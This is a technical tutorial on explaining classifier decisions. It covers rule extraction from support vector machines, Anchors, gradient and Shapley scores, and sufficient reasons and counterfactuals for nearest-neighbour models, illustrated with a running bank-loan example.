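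In 2005, Fung and colleagues published a tidier method for the linear machine. It places a box against the flat boundary, choosing the one with the largest volume or the most cases inside. This leaves one uncovered region per feature, and the method places another box in each region that still contains cases. The result resembles the staircase of rules in the previous section. The boxes never overlap, but a complete cover may need infinitely many of them. The method depends on a flat boundary, so it cannot explain the circle.

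### Learning rules from the machine's answers

The simplest pedagogical method fits a surrogate tree to the machine's predictions, as one can for a random forest. Martens and colleagues illustrate one benefit with an artificial data set whose two classes overlap heavily. A support vector machine classified 90% of the test cases correctly. Replacing the real outcomes with its predictions gave all points on the same side of the boundary the same class, so the tree was trained on labels that didn't contradict each other. The machine can also label invented cases, so the tree can have as much training data as it needs.

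It matters where the invented cases lie. The Active Learning-Based Approach (ALBA) of Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) works in four steps:

1. Train the support vector machine.
2. Create extra cases close to its support vectors, which are typically near the boundary.
3. Ask the machine for the class of each new case.
4. Train a rule learner on the enlarged data.

A tree needs most of its detail near the boundary, and ALBA supplies extra examples there. On several public data sets, these examples made the rules more accurate and easier to understand.

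Trepan, a 1996 method developed for neural networks, instead creates new cases within the tree. An ordinary tree has fewer cases left at each level, so it chooses its deepest tests using little data. When a branch has fewer than a minimum number of cases, Trepan adds more by drawing from the distribution of each feature, and the support vector machine labels them. Trepan's tests can also have the form "at least M of these N conditions", so a single test would state the whole 15-question majority policy from the logistic regression section.

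Martens and colleagues applied the rule learner RIPPER to a support vector machine trained on German credit data. RIPPER produced five rules that classify applicants as bad and counted everyone else as good. The first rule covers people with an overdrawn current account who rent their home. If none of the first three rules applies, the fourth classifies as bad anyone who has never borrowed or has duly repaid every loan. They call this rule unintuitive and warn that such rules can prevent a bank from using the model. The rule alone does not show whether the support vector machine penalises good repayment or whether RIPPER introduced the pattern. To find out, the bank could change the credit history in some applicants' records and run the machine again.

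High fidelity does not guarantee that a rule explains the decision about a particular person. If the rules match the machine on 95% of test cases, one applicant in 20 gets a rule for a decision the machine did not make, and the rule itself does not show which applicant that is. A bank can check by comparing the rule's answer with the machine's before it sends the explanation. The early results also need caution because, as *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* notes, researchers who extracted rules from support vector machines very rarely used tenfold cross-validation. This procedure tests a method on ten different parts of the data, so the result does not depend on one lucky split.

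### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced Anchors in 2018 as a way to find a rule for one prediction by any classifier. The precision of a rule is the probability that a randomly drawn case that satisfies the rule gets the same class as the person. Anchors looks for a rule A with

P(precision of A ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is the required precision, often 0.95, and δ is the accepted risk that sampling error has made the rule look better than it is.

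As Barbado and colleagues describe it, the Anchors search starts with rules of one condition, draws variations of the person's data that satisfy each rule, and runs the classifier on them. It treats the choice of which rule to sample next as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. This concentrates the samples on promising rules. If any rules reach the threshold, Anchors returns the one with the greatest coverage. Otherwise it keeps the best few, adds a condition to each and repeats the process. Barbado and colleagues warn that the results are very sensitive to the initial settings and that the search still makes many calls to the classifier.

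The definition permits counterexamples, as the loan machine with the offset of −0.4 shows. One rule for our applicant is "income at least 60 and debt at most 10". If we sample evenly from the cases it covers, with incomes up to 100, the machine approves about 96.3% of them. The rule therefore passes a threshold of 0.95, although it covers the person who earns 100 and owes nothing, whom the machine rejects. A threshold of 1 would not solve the problem, because a finite sample can miss rare exceptions. If 1% of the covered cases are exceptions, 100 random draws will miss all of them 37% of the time.

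The precision also depends on how Anchors draws its cases. If few applicants earn more than 96, sampling from realistic incomes will give a precision close to 100%. That may be enough for most applicants, but not for an auditor looking for unfair treatment of unusual ones.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared Anchors with the irreducible reasons they had listed for naive Bayes classifiers. For each prediction, they took the features that appeared most often in those reasons and counted how many of them the Anchors rule used. The overlap was usually substantial, but in more than 2,000 cases there was none. Those rules could still be valid, since a valid reason can use uncommon features, but the researchers consider them less trustworthy. Anchors also took 1.55 seconds per explanation on average, far longer than the exact method.

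### Scores for features instead of rules

Other methods give up the rule and score each feature. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used the local gradient, which is the change in the output for a small increase in each feature. For the Gaussian kernel, the gradient of the score for feature j is

−2γ × Σ αᵢyᵢK(uᵢ, x)(xⱼ − uᵢⱼ),

where uᵢⱼ is borrower i's value for that feature. For our applicant this gives +0.024 per extra thousand of income and −0.038 per extra thousand of debt, as one would expect.

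Far from the data, the gradient can point the wrong way. Without the offset, the machine approves when income − 2 × debt is at least 20, so more income and less debt always bring a person closer to approval. But for the person with no income and a debt of 50, the gradient is −0.007 for income and +0.001 for debt, so a bank that based its advice on the gradient would tell them to earn less and borrow more. The score is negative only because this person slightly resembles the borrower who defaulted. Moving further from the boundary makes them less like any borrower in the data, which raises the score towards 0.

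Baehrens and colleagues recognised this problem and replaced the machine with a second model, which estimates the probability of each class from the relative closeness of examples the machine has labelled. They then used the gradient of that probability to explain predictions. For a machine that distinguished handwritten twos from eights, the second model disagreed with the machine on 2% of test images, and the gradients showed which strokes to add or remove to turn one digit into the other. However, the gradient can be zero at the centre of a cluster. A second derivative may then show which feature matters, but not whether it should increase or decrease.

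Gradients can still show what a model has learned about particular cases. In the same paper, a related kernel method predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations. A structure called an epoxide generally raised the predicted risk but not in steroids, an exception that chemists already knew about and that a single weight for epoxides could not have captured.

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, solve the wrong-way problem without a second model. Write S₊ for the total weighted similarity to borrowers who repaid and S₋ for the total for those who defaulted. Without an offset, the machine approves when S₊ − S₋ is at least 0. Their method in effect uses

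log(S₊ / S₋) / γ,

which has the same sign and so gives the same decisions. An offset joins one of the two totals as a constant. With our two borrowers, this new score is the squared distance to the borrower who defaulted minus the squared distance to the one who repaid. Each thousand of income adds 40 and each thousand of debt subtracts 80, everywhere in the domain, so the person with no income now gets sensible directions.

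With more borrowers, the paper rewrites the ratio as a set of linear comparisons, one for each pair of a borrower who repaid and one who defaulted. It combines them using a soft maximum over those who repaid and a soft minimum over those who defaulted. Roughly, an applicant is approved if, for every borrower who defaulted, some borrower who repaid is a closer match.

The method then divides the applicant's score of 800 among the features by comparing the applicant with a reference point. If the reference is the average person, and that person earns 50 and owes 20, income gets 400 and debt gets 800. If the reference is the midpoint between the two borrowers, which has an income of 60 and a debt of 20, income gets nothing and debt gets 800. The paper uses a reference between the average person and the midpoint, closer to the midpoint when γ is large. A bank that reports such scores should state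 the reference it used, because that choice can determine whether income counts at all.

Shapley values also require a reference, here the average person. To compute them, we replace the average person's values with the applicant's one feature at a time, then average each feature's effect on the score over all possible orders. In the loan machine without an offset, the average person scores −0.22. Changing income first adds 0.22, and then changing debt adds 0.45. If debt is changed first, it adds 0.42, and income then adds 0.25. The Shapley values are therefore 0.24 for income and 0.44 for debt.

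With *n* features there are 2ⁿ combinations of old and new values, so the method SHAP usually estimates the result from a sample. For a Gaussian kernel and a fixed reference person, we can compute the result exactly. The similarity to each support vector is a product of one factor per feature, so we can add up all combinations with the same number of new values together. The number of steps then grows as a power of *n* instead of doubling with each feature.

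Bley and colleagues tested several scoring methods on 11 data sets. They removed features in order of score, filled in plausible replacements, and recorded +1 while the class stayed the same and −1 after it flipped. A low average means the method found the features that mattered. The table gives results for six of the data sets, after rescaling to make the γ values comparable.

| Data set | γ | Gradient × feature value | SHAP | Removing one feature at a time | 2025 method |
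|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| Raisin | 0.3 | 0.646 | 0.601 | 0.617 | 0.611 |
| Car Evaluation | 3 | 0.203 | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| BreastMNIST (images) | 3 | 0.222 | 0.345 | 0.185 | 0.040 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (images) | 3 | 0.589 | 0.587 | 0.494 | 0.354 |
| Wine Quality | 10 | 0.460 | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.277 |

At a γ of 0.01, the support vector machine is almost linear and the methods hardly differ. The new method was best on six of the 11 data sets and second on two, with its largest gains on images. SHAP used only ten random orders per explanation, so using more might narrow the gap, but the new method needs no more computation than two ordinary predictions. It also works for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

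In the wine data, the scores showed why a kernel machine is hard to describe with short rules. Among wines low in chloride, predicted quality was highest at a moderate amount of sugar, while among wines high in chloride, more sugar always lowered it. A rule about sugar would therefore have to include chloride too.

### What an exact reason would require

None of these methods gives a sufficient reason. To prove that a reason is sufficient, we have to show that the score stays at 0 or above even for the worst values of the free features. In a linear machine, we can find those values one feature at a time. In the loan machine with the offset, however, the worst income depends on debt. If income can range from 60 to 100, the worst value is 100 when debt is 10 and 60 when debt is 20. We therefore have to search over the features jointly, and a curved score can have many separate low points.

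For a Gaussian kernel, one can still prove a range rule by bounding the score:

1. For each borrower who repaid, find the point in the box farthest from them, which gives the lowest possible similarity. For each who defaulted, find the nearest point, which gives the highest.
2. Put these similarities into the formula. If the result is at least 0, the machine approves everyone in the box.
3. Otherwise, look for a rejected case in the box. If none turns up, split the box and repeat the steps for each part.

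For "income from 60 to 80 and debt at most 10", the bound is 0.82 − 0.37 − 0.40 = 0.05, which proves the rule in one step. Proving the rule with the income limit raised to 96 takes four pieces, split at 80, 90 and 94. At 97 the rule fails, because the machine rejects someone who earns 97 and owes 10.

The same check can test a sufficient reason if we fix some features and let the others range over their whole domains. But this can take too much computation, since halving the range of each of 20 free features just once produces more than a million pieces. A quadratic kernel does not avoid the problem, because minimizing a general quadratic score over a box is also hard in the worst case. A bank can therefore prove its rules when its model uses three features, but with 50 it may have to present a rule as approximate and state how it tested the rule.

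## Nearest neighbours: from similar cases to conditions on features

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores past cases, rather than weights or a tree, and classifies a new case by a vote among the *k* closest. Usually *k* is odd to prevent ties. The bank can explain an approval by showing the past cases that decided it. To get a rule about income and debt instead, we have to work out which values keep a person closer to approved cases than to rejected ones.

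### When similar cases are enough

Suppose the bank considers only income and debt, uses *k* = 1 and has stored three past cases. If we measure income and debt in tens of thousands, the applicant who earns 60,000 and owes 10,000 is the point (6, 1).

| Stored case | Income and debt | Outcome | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 1) | Approved | 1 |
| B | (3, 1) | Rejected | 3 |
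| C | (6, 5) | Rejected | 4 |

Case A is the closest, so the bank approves. It can tell the applicant that the most similar past customer earned 70,000, owed 10,000 and was also approved. Because there are only two features and both are familiar, the applicant can compare the numbers and judge whether the cases really are alike. This kind of explanation is attractive enough that a model was designed to give neural networks the same ability, and *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* improves that model.

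Explaining a decision by showing the closest case works less well with hundreds of features. The applicant would get two long lists of numbers that differ slightly almost everywhere, with no sign of which differences mattered. Barceló and colleagues (2025) argue for explanations in terms of features for this reason. The closest case may also not be very close. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that when there are many features, very few stored cases generally lie near the one in question. If cases were spread evenly, a box containing 1% of them would span 10% of each feature's range with two features, but 91% with 50.

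Even with few features, the neighbours do not show which feature was decisive. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) makes this point and proposes scoring each feature by the person's average difference from the nearest cases of the other class, minus their average difference from the nearest cases of their own class. If we use one case from each class, the applicant differs from B by 3 in income and from A by 1, so income scores 2. Debt scores 0 because all three people owe the same amount, even though a large enough rise in debt would get the applicant rejected. If we average over both rejected cases, income scores 0.5 and debt scores 2, which reverses the ranking. The method of Bley and colleagues for kernel machines also gives feature scores for nearest neighbours, but feature scores do not show how much debt would lead to rejection.

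### The inequality inside each comparison

For that we need the condition under which a person x is at least as close to an approved case a as to a rejected case c. With ordinary straight-line distance, also called Euclidean distance, we can compare squared distances:

(x − a)·(x − a) ≤ (x − c)·(x − c).

When we multiply this out, x·x appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is

(a − c)·x ≥ ½ (a − c)·(a + c).

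The right-hand side is a fixed number, so this is a weighted inequality. Each feature's weight is the difference between its values in the two stored cases, so a feature with the same value in both has zero weight.

Comparing A with B gives a − c = (4, 0), and the inequality becomes 4 × income ≥ 20, or

income ≥ 5.

Comparing A with C gives a − c = (1, −4), and therefore

income − 4 × debt ≥ −5.5.

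The bank approves exactly the people who satisfy both conditions, if a tie counts as approval. The first condition is a threshold of 50,000. The second allows 2,500 more debt for every extra 10,000 of income. The debt limit is 28,750 at the applicant's income of 60,000, and 38,750 at an income of 100,000.

To get a range rule, we use the worst corner, as with the linear support vector machine. The lowest permitted income is 50,000, and at that income debt can be at most 26,250. The rule "income at least 50,000 and debt at most 26,250" therefore guarantees approval. It covers 81% of the approved region when incomes go up to 100,000 and debts up to 50,000. The rest of the region covers people with higher debts and enough income to offset them.

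Real data sets contain far more cases, but many of the inequalities are redundant. If the bank had also rejected someone who earned 20,000 and owed 10,000, the comparison with A would require an income of at least 45,000, which the condition from B already ensures. Barceló and colleagues point to research on removing redundant stored cases, which could make explanations faster to compute.

When there are several approved cases, each has its own set of inequalities, with one inequality per rejected case. Each set describes a region with flat sides, and the bank approves anyone who falls in at least one region. A range rule that stays inside a single region is valid, but it may be narrower than necessary, because a person who leaves one approved region may enter another.

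To test whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, we fix those features at the applicant's values and look for someone who is closer to a rejected case than to every approved one. For example, with income fixed at 60,000, anyone who owes more than 28,750 is closer to C than to A, so income alone does not guarantee approval. With debt fixed at 10,000, anyone who earns less than 50,000 is closer to B than to A, so debt alone does not either. The applicant's only irreducible sufficient reason is therefore {income, debt}.

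### Changing the units can change the decision

A tree makes the same decisions whether the bank records debt in thousands or in tens of thousands, provided that the thresholds change to match. Nearest neighbours may make different decisions, because switching from tens of thousands to thousands makes every difference in debt ten times larger, which multiplies debt's contribution to the squared distance by a hundred.

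| Scale used for the distance | Distance to A | Distance to C | Highest debt approved at an income of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in tens of thousands | 1 | 4 | 28,750 |
| Income in tens of thousands, debt in thousands | 1 | 40 | About 30,000 |
| Each as a share of its domain | 0.1 | 0.8 | About 29,700 |
| Income in thousands, debt in tens of thousands | 10 | 4 | None |

In the second row, debt dominates the comparison, so the income difference between A and C hardly matters and the limit moves towards 30,000, halfway between their debts. In the last row, income dominates. The applicant has the same income as C, so C becomes the closest case and the bank rejects the applicant, although no one's finances have changed.

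*Combining gravitational wave search pipelines to find subthreshold signals in GWTC-5.0* (2026), which uses nearest neighbours as one of several classifiers, notes that the method's performance depends on *k*, the scaling of the features and the choice of distance. Dividing each feature by its domain or standard deviation is a common precaution, but as with the linear machine's counterfactuals, it still involves a choice about how to weigh income against debt. A rule taken from a nearest-neighbour classifier is valid only for the scale the classifier used, so the bank needs to convert the limits back to ordinary units before showing them to anyone.

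### More neighbours, more regions

With *k* = 3, the bank approves a person if at least two of the three closest cases were approved. A person can then be approved even if the closest case was rejected, which makes the conditions more complicated.

Suppose the bank adds an approved case D, who earned 80,000 and owed 10,000. There are now two approved and two rejected cases, so both A and D must be among the closest three. This happens in two ways:

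- A and D are both at least as close as B. This requires an income of at least 55,000.
- A and D are both at least as close as C. This requires income − 4 × debt ≥ −5.5 and income − 2 × debt ≥ 1, in tens of thousands.

Either condition is enough. The applicant's income of 60,000 satisfies the first, so income alone is now a sufficient reason. With *k* = 1 and the same four cases, a sufficient reason would still need both features. The new rule also approves someone with exactly the income and debt of C, whom the bank rejected. C is that person's closest case, but A and D are the next closest and outvote it.

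Barceló and colleagues give the general form. A person is approved if we can choose (*k* + 1)/2 approved cases and set aside at most (*k* − 1)/2 rejected ones so that every chosen case is at least as close to the person as every remaining rejected case. Each choice gives one region with flat sides. If the bank has 1,000 approved and 1,000 rejected cases, there are 1,000 regions to consider for *k* = 1. For *k* = 3, there are 499,500 pairs of approved cases and 1,000 rejected cases to set aside, which makes about 500 million regions. In general, the number of regions is at most the number of stored cases raised to the power 2*k*.

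Many of these combinations describe no one, because some sets of cases are never the nearest neighbours of any point. The sets that do occur correspond to the cells of a higher-order Voronoi diagram, which divides space according to which *k* stored points are nearest (*On the Structure of Higher Order Voronoi Cells*, 2018). In the plane, each cell is a convex polygon because it is an intersection of half-planes (*Limits of Voronoi Diagrams*). *Linear Expected Complexity for Directional and Multiplicative Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) gives the whole diagram a worst-case complexity of at most a constant times *n* × *k* for *n* points. That is far below 500 million for the bank's 2,000 cases, but the bound applies only to two features.

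The cell containing a person is enough to give a valid rule for them, without the rest of the diagram, because the same three cases are closest everywhere in that cell. With 2,000 stored cases, describing the cell takes 3 × 1,997 = 5,991 inequalities, many of them redundant. However, the cell is usually smaller than the region in which the decision stays the same, because the neighbours can change without changing the majority.

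Bley and colleagues show that the decision itself can be checked by comparing only one distance from each class. For *k* = 3, the bank approves if the second-closest approved case is at least as close as the second-closest rejected one. For the gravitational-wave data, tests on held-out parts of the data led to *k* = 19, so the comparison is between the tenth-closest cases of each class. That comparison is easy, but a description of all the inputs that pass it has to allow for every possible group of ten cases.

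### City-block distance bends the boundary

City-block distance adds up the differences in each feature without squaring them. Someone who differs from a stored case by 2 in income and 3 in debt is at a distance of 5. This is easier to explain to a customer than straight-line distance, but the terms that cancelled above do not cancel here, so the boundary between two cases usually has bends.

For A and C, the condition for approval becomes:

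- Up to an income of 60,000, debt can be at most 25,000.
- Between 60,000 and 70,000, each extra 1,000 of income allows 1,000 more debt.
- Above 70,000, debt can be at most 35,000, however high the income.

The boundary bends at the incomes of the two stored cases. Between those values, a higher income brings a person closer to A and further from C. Outside that range, it changes both distances by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which case is closer. Every feature has these three zones, and each combination of zones can have its own flat piece of boundary. With 20 features, a single comparison divides the space into up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, regions.

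City-block distance can also produce ties over large areas. If a rejected case had an income of 60,000 and a debt of 20,000, everyone who earns at least 70,000 and owes at least 20,000 would be equally far from that case and from A. The bank's decisions about all of them would depend on how its software breaks ties.

### Which explanations are easy to compute

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is to find each kind of explanation for different distances and values of *k*. In the table, "easy" and "hard" mean the same as in the earlier comparison of trees and linear models, for a fixed *k*. For yes/no features, they used the Hamming distance.

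| Task | Euclidean, any fixed *k* | City-block or Hamming, *k* = 1 | City-block, *k* ≥ 3 | Hamming, *k* ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Find an irreducible one | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Find the smallest one | Hard | Hard | Hard | Harder still |
| Find the nearest counterfactual | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The results in the first column follow from the regions having flat sides. To check whether a reason is sufficient, we fix the chosen features and use a linear programme to test whether each region of the other class still contains a point. If none does, the reason is sufficient. Because this check is easy, finding an irreducible reason is also easy. To find the nearest counterfactual, we find the closest point in each region of the other class, which is a standard optimisation problem, and keep the closest of these points.

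For city-block and Hamming distance with *k* = 1, we can use an even simpler check. We take each stored case of the other class in turn and copy its values into the free features. If none of the resulting people changes class, the reason is sufficient. To test whether the applicant's income alone is sufficient, we keep it at 60,000 and try the debts of B and C. With C's debt of 50,000, the person is identical to C and is rejected, so income alone is not sufficient. The check works because moving a free feature to the copied case's value reduces the distance to that case by the full length of the move, and the distance to any other case cannot fall by more.

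This shortcut can fail for Euclidean distance. Suppose the bank has stored only A and one rejected case, who earned 25,000 and owed 30,000. If we fix the applicant's income at 60,000 and copy the rejected case's debt, the resulting person is still closer to A. Under city-block distance, this check is enough to show that income is a sufficient reason. Under Euclidean distance, however, a person with the same income and a debt above 48,125 is closer to the rejected case. Copying stored values cannot find this counterexample because its debt is higher than that of either stored case.

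With three neighbours, the shortcut also fails for city-block distance, because a person may need to be close to two cases at once. The proof uses only four stored cases. One approved case has the value 0 for every feature, and the other has twice some chosen number for each feature. Two rejected cases lie halfway between them. For the majority to be approvals, both approved cases must be at least as close to the person as the rejected ones. Compared with the rejected cases, setting a feature to 0 brings the person closer to the first approved case by the chosen number and further from the second by the same amount. Setting it to the higher value does the opposite. Both approved cases can be close enough only if the chosen numbers split into two groups with equal sums. Finding such a split is a classic hard problem, so the difficulty can come entirely from the number of features, even when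 the bank has hardly any data.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard in every column. Barceló and colleagues show this using the known hard problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. Each point becomes a feature, and each link becomes a stored case of the other class. A sufficient reason must fix at least one of the two features for each link, so the smallest reason gives the smallest choice of points. For Hamming distance with *k* of 3 or more, the task is harder still, because even checking a proposed answer is hard.

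Counterfactuals are harder to find under city-block distance than under Euclidean distance, even though city-block distance looks simpler. The problem is hard even with one stored case in each class. Suppose a rejected person wants to become closer to the approved case than to the rejected one by changing several features. Under city-block distance, changing a feature affects the difference between the person's distances to the two cases only while its value lies between theirs. Any change needed to reach that range adds to the total change without helping. Each feature therefore resembles an item with a weight and a value, and the person needs enough value for the lowest total weight, which is the knapsack problem. Under Euclidean distance, every small change in a feature counts from the start, in proportion to the difference between the two cases in that feature.

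The Euclidean column lists problems as easy only when *k* is fixed. The methods go through the possible groups of neighbours, so their running time grows steeply with *k*, and they are of little practical use to a bank with *k* = 19. For counterfactuals, Barceló and colleagues prove that this growth is probably unavoidable. To change the class, a person must move close to several cases of the other class at once, which takes the smallest change when those cases are close to one another. Finding such a group is as hard as finding a set of people in a large network who all know each other.

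### Counterfactuals and the nearest stored case

A simple way to produce a counterfactual is to show the closest stored case that the classifier puts in the other class. The advantage is that someone actually had that combination of values, but the case is usually further away than it needs to be to change the class. For our applicant with *k* = 1, the closest rejected case is B, whose income is 30,000 lower, although an income just below 50,000 would already have led to rejection.

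Carrizosa, De Leone and Magagnini (2025) measured this difference in *Counterfactual explanations with the k-Nearest Neighborhood classifier and uncertain data*, using the Boston Housing data (506 records, 13 features). They took ten records that the classifier did not place above the median price and looked for the smallest change to each that would make the classifier place it above the median. With *k* = 3 and all features scaled from 0 to 1, the closest stored record with the desired class was 0.57 away on average, compared with 0.27 for the best possible counterfactual. The ratio was also about two for *k* = 5 and *k* = 7. For one record, the closest stored case was 17 times as far away as the best possible counterfactual.

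The stored case is still a useful starting point. The same paper describes a search that shifts it at random, finds its new neighbours and then moves it as close to the original record as those neighbours allow. For nine of the ten records, the search closed at least half the gap to the best counterfactual, in under a minute on average, but it found no improvement for the tenth. Carrizosa and colleagues also adapted the method to inexact data by replacing each record with a small box of possible values and measuring distances between boxes.

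Researchers have used integer programming, which handles yes/no choices together with ordinary numbers, to find the best counterfactual exactly. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) introduced the first such model for nearest neighbours, to its authors' knowledge. Each stored case has a variable that is 1 if the case is among the *k* closest to the counterfactual and 0 otherwise. Another variable gives the radius of a disk around the counterfactual that contains exactly those *k* cases. The solver looks for the smallest change that puts enough cases of the desired class inside the disk.

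This becomes slow when there are many stored cases. Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*, reduced the problem in three ways:

- They discarded stored cases too far away to matter. For our applicant, B is a known counterfactual at a distance of 3, so a better one must lie within 3. Every such point is within 4 of A, and a stored case more than 7 from the applicant can therefore never be the closest.
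- They left out most cases of the undesired class at first and added them back only when the proposed answer turned out to be wrong.
- They treated groups of cases of the desired class as single units and split a group only when necessary.

The tests used city-block distance on nine data sets, with up to 4,000 stored cases and values of *k* from 5 to 35. The average time fell from 780 seconds with the earlier model to 451 seconds with the best combination, which used a constraint solver instead of integer programming. These averages count every run that failed to finish within an hour as 3,600 seconds, so the true averages are higher. The tests also included restrictions a bank would need, such as keeping a person's sex at birth fixed and allowing age only to increase.

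Counterfactuals can be most helpful when there are too many features to compare by eye. Barceló and colleagues trained a classifier with *k* = 1 on black-and-white images of handwritten fours and nines, each with 784 pixels. It correctly classified one image as a four because the closest stored image was a four. The nearest counterfactual changed 13 pixels, and the classifier labelled the result a nine. Those pixels marked the part of the digit that distinguishes the two shapes, which cannot be identified from the stored image alone. But they are not a sufficient reason for the original answer, because keeping them fixed does not guarantee that the image will still be classified as a four if the other 771 pixels can change.

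### Running times

Barceló and colleagues also timed how long explanations take to compute on a 2020 laptop, using handwritten digits and random yes/no data. They reduced the images to various sizes and used only part of the 60,000 training images. They computed irreducible reasons with city-block distance and the copying method, using a fast search library to find the closest case each time. They describe this library as key to the method's performance. For counterfactuals on the digits, they used Euclidean distance.

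For yes/no features, where finding the nearest counterfactual is hard, they compared integer programming with a solver for logical formulas. Integer programming was much better at solving larger problems, but it ran on eight processor threads and the logic solver on one, so the comparison does not show which approach is better. They report that explanations are practical for hundreds of features and up to about a thousand stored cases, though their introduction mentions thousands of cases in under two minutes.

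All these experiments used *k* = 1, which avoids the growth in the number of regions and keeps the copying method valid. They provide little evidence about a bank that uses five or 19 neighbours, for which an irreducible reason under city-block distance is already hard to find. They also cover only two classes at a time. With *k* = 1, extra classes make no difference, because we can merge all the classes other than the person's own. With three or more neighbours, Barceló and colleagues can find Euclidean counterfactuals efficiently if the number of classes is fixed, but they leave open whether this is possible when that number can grow. A bank that adds "refer to a person" as a third outcome still has a fixed number of classes.

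## Test the explanation before someone relies on it

A short, plausible rule for one prediction can still misdescribe the classifier. Before an applicant or employee relies on a rule, the bank should ask five questions. It should ask them in order, because a rule with a counterexample is false and needs no further testing.

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Does any possible input satisfy the rule but get another class? | We find one such input |
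| How many real cases does the rule cover? | It covers only the case it explains |
| How many other rules are equally valid, and who chose this one? | The reason changes with the order in which we try the features, and nobody can justify the order |
| Does the rule depend on impossible combinations of features? | A condition only excludes people who cannot exist, or the rule names a feature the classifier ignores |
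| How confident is the classifier across all the cases the rule covers? | Some covered cases score only just above the cut-off |

### Search for a counterexample

The counterexample searches described in earlier sections, such as calculating a linear model's score at the rule's worst corner, all need access to the model. A bank that buys its scores from another company may only be able to submit cases and read the answers, and would then have to test the rule on a sample. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) analysed this approach in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*. Testing a rule this way takes time proportional to the number of cases times the number of features, however complicated the classifier is.

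But the result holds only for the sample. In one of their examples, a classifier returns "yes" if a case has both of the first two features or both of the last two. In a sample of six cases, the first feature never occurs without the second. The first feature alone therefore looks like a sufficient reason for a "yes", but a case with only that feature gets a "no".

A larger random sample lets us estimate an upper limit on how common such exceptions are. If we test 300 random cases that satisfy the rule and the model gives them all the same class, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such cases are exceptions. Counterexamples can still exist, as they can for an Anchors rule.

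Comparing explanations can expose errors without access to the model. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that recognises mammals. It gives "milks its young" as the reason a mouse is a mammal and "lays eggs" as the reason an eagle is not. A platypus does both, so the two reasons cannot both be sufficient. Similarly, a bank might tell one person "approved because your income is at least 40" and another "rejected because your debt is above 20". Someone who earns 50 and owes 30 satisfies both rules but can get only one decision, so at least one rule is false. Such conflicts can arise between reasons tested only on a sample, but never between exact sufficient reasons.

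### Count the real cases

Many possible inputs rarely occur, so the bank should measure coverage on real applicants, preferably recent ones whose data wasn't used to build the rule.

A rule that covers only one person can still be correct, as most rules for the 30-feature linear machine were. But an employee learns nothing from it about the next applicant, and the person it covers may learn only that their exact combination of values led to the decision. In that case, the bank can try a different irreducible reason, widen the ranges in another order or give a counterfactual instead.

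### Ask who chose the reason

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, describe a lender that approves an applicant who meets at least one of three criteria:

- They are over 20 and want the loan for education.
- Their credit score is above 700.
- Their bank balance is above 50,000.

An applicant aged 30 wants an education loan and has a credit score of 750 and 60,000 in the bank. The lender's decision has three irreducible reasons: age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. If the lender shows only "age and purpose", the applicant cannot tell whether their credit score played any part. They also cannot tell that their credit score would have been enough by itself, whereas their age would not.

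A lender can also use its choice of reason to avoid discussing age, by showing a valid reason that mentions only the credit score. An auditor who wants to know whether age can affect decisions therefore needs all the reasons, or at least a search for one that includes age. For customers, the lender can fix a selection rule in advance, such as "the shortest reason, and among equally short ones the one that covers the most past applicants", and apply it to everyone.

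Biradar and colleagues instead combine all the reasons into a score for each feature. They propose three ways to do this:

- Count the reasons that contain the feature. All four features in the example score 1.
- Add up 1 / (number of features) over those reasons, so that short reasons count for more. Age and purpose score ½, while credit score and bank balance score 1.
- Use only the shortest reason that contains the feature. The scores in the example are again ½ and 1, but a feature that appears in ten reasons of five features each would score 0.2 instead of 2.

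All of these methods give a score of zero to a feature that appears in no irreducible reason. SHAP, the sampling method for feature scores, can give such a feature a positive score. But the combined scores can no longer be read as a rule. A reader who sees ½ for age and ½ for purpose cannot tell that the two guarantee approval only together. Calculating the scores exactly also requires a list of all the reasons, and there can be many thousands.

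### Exclude people who cannot exist

Excluding impossible inputs can shorten sufficient reasons, as noted in the first section, but Cooper and Amgoud show that it can also create misleading ones.

Suppose the bank records whether applicants have ever borrowed and whether they have ever defaulted, and its classifier approves anyone who has never defaulted. Someone who has never borrowed cannot have defaulted. Once we exclude applicants who have defaulted without borrowing, "has never borrowed" guarantees approval and counts as an irreducible reason, although the classifier does not use borrowing history. An applicant might wrongly conclude that the bank prefers people with no credit history.

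Cooper and Amgoud solve this by discarding a reason if another valid reason covers all the same possible people and some others. "Has never defaulted" covers everyone who has never borrowed and everyone who borrowed and did not default, so it replaces the misleading reason. Their own example is a classifier that returns "yes" for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are both irreducible reasons. Only women can be pregnant in this example, so "woman" covers everyone "pregnant" covers, and they keep only "woman".

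Comparing coverage can discard a very large number of reasons. Suppose the bank asks the 15 yes/no questions from the logistic regression section and also stores a field called "passed", which is "yes" exactly when at least eight answers are "yes". The classifier reads only that field. For someone who answered "yes" to everything, any eight answers guarantee a pass, so there are 6,435 irreducible reasons in addition to "passed". Comparing coverage leaves only "passed", which describes what the classifier does. The applicant may still want to know how they passed, but that question is about the questionnaire, not the classifier.

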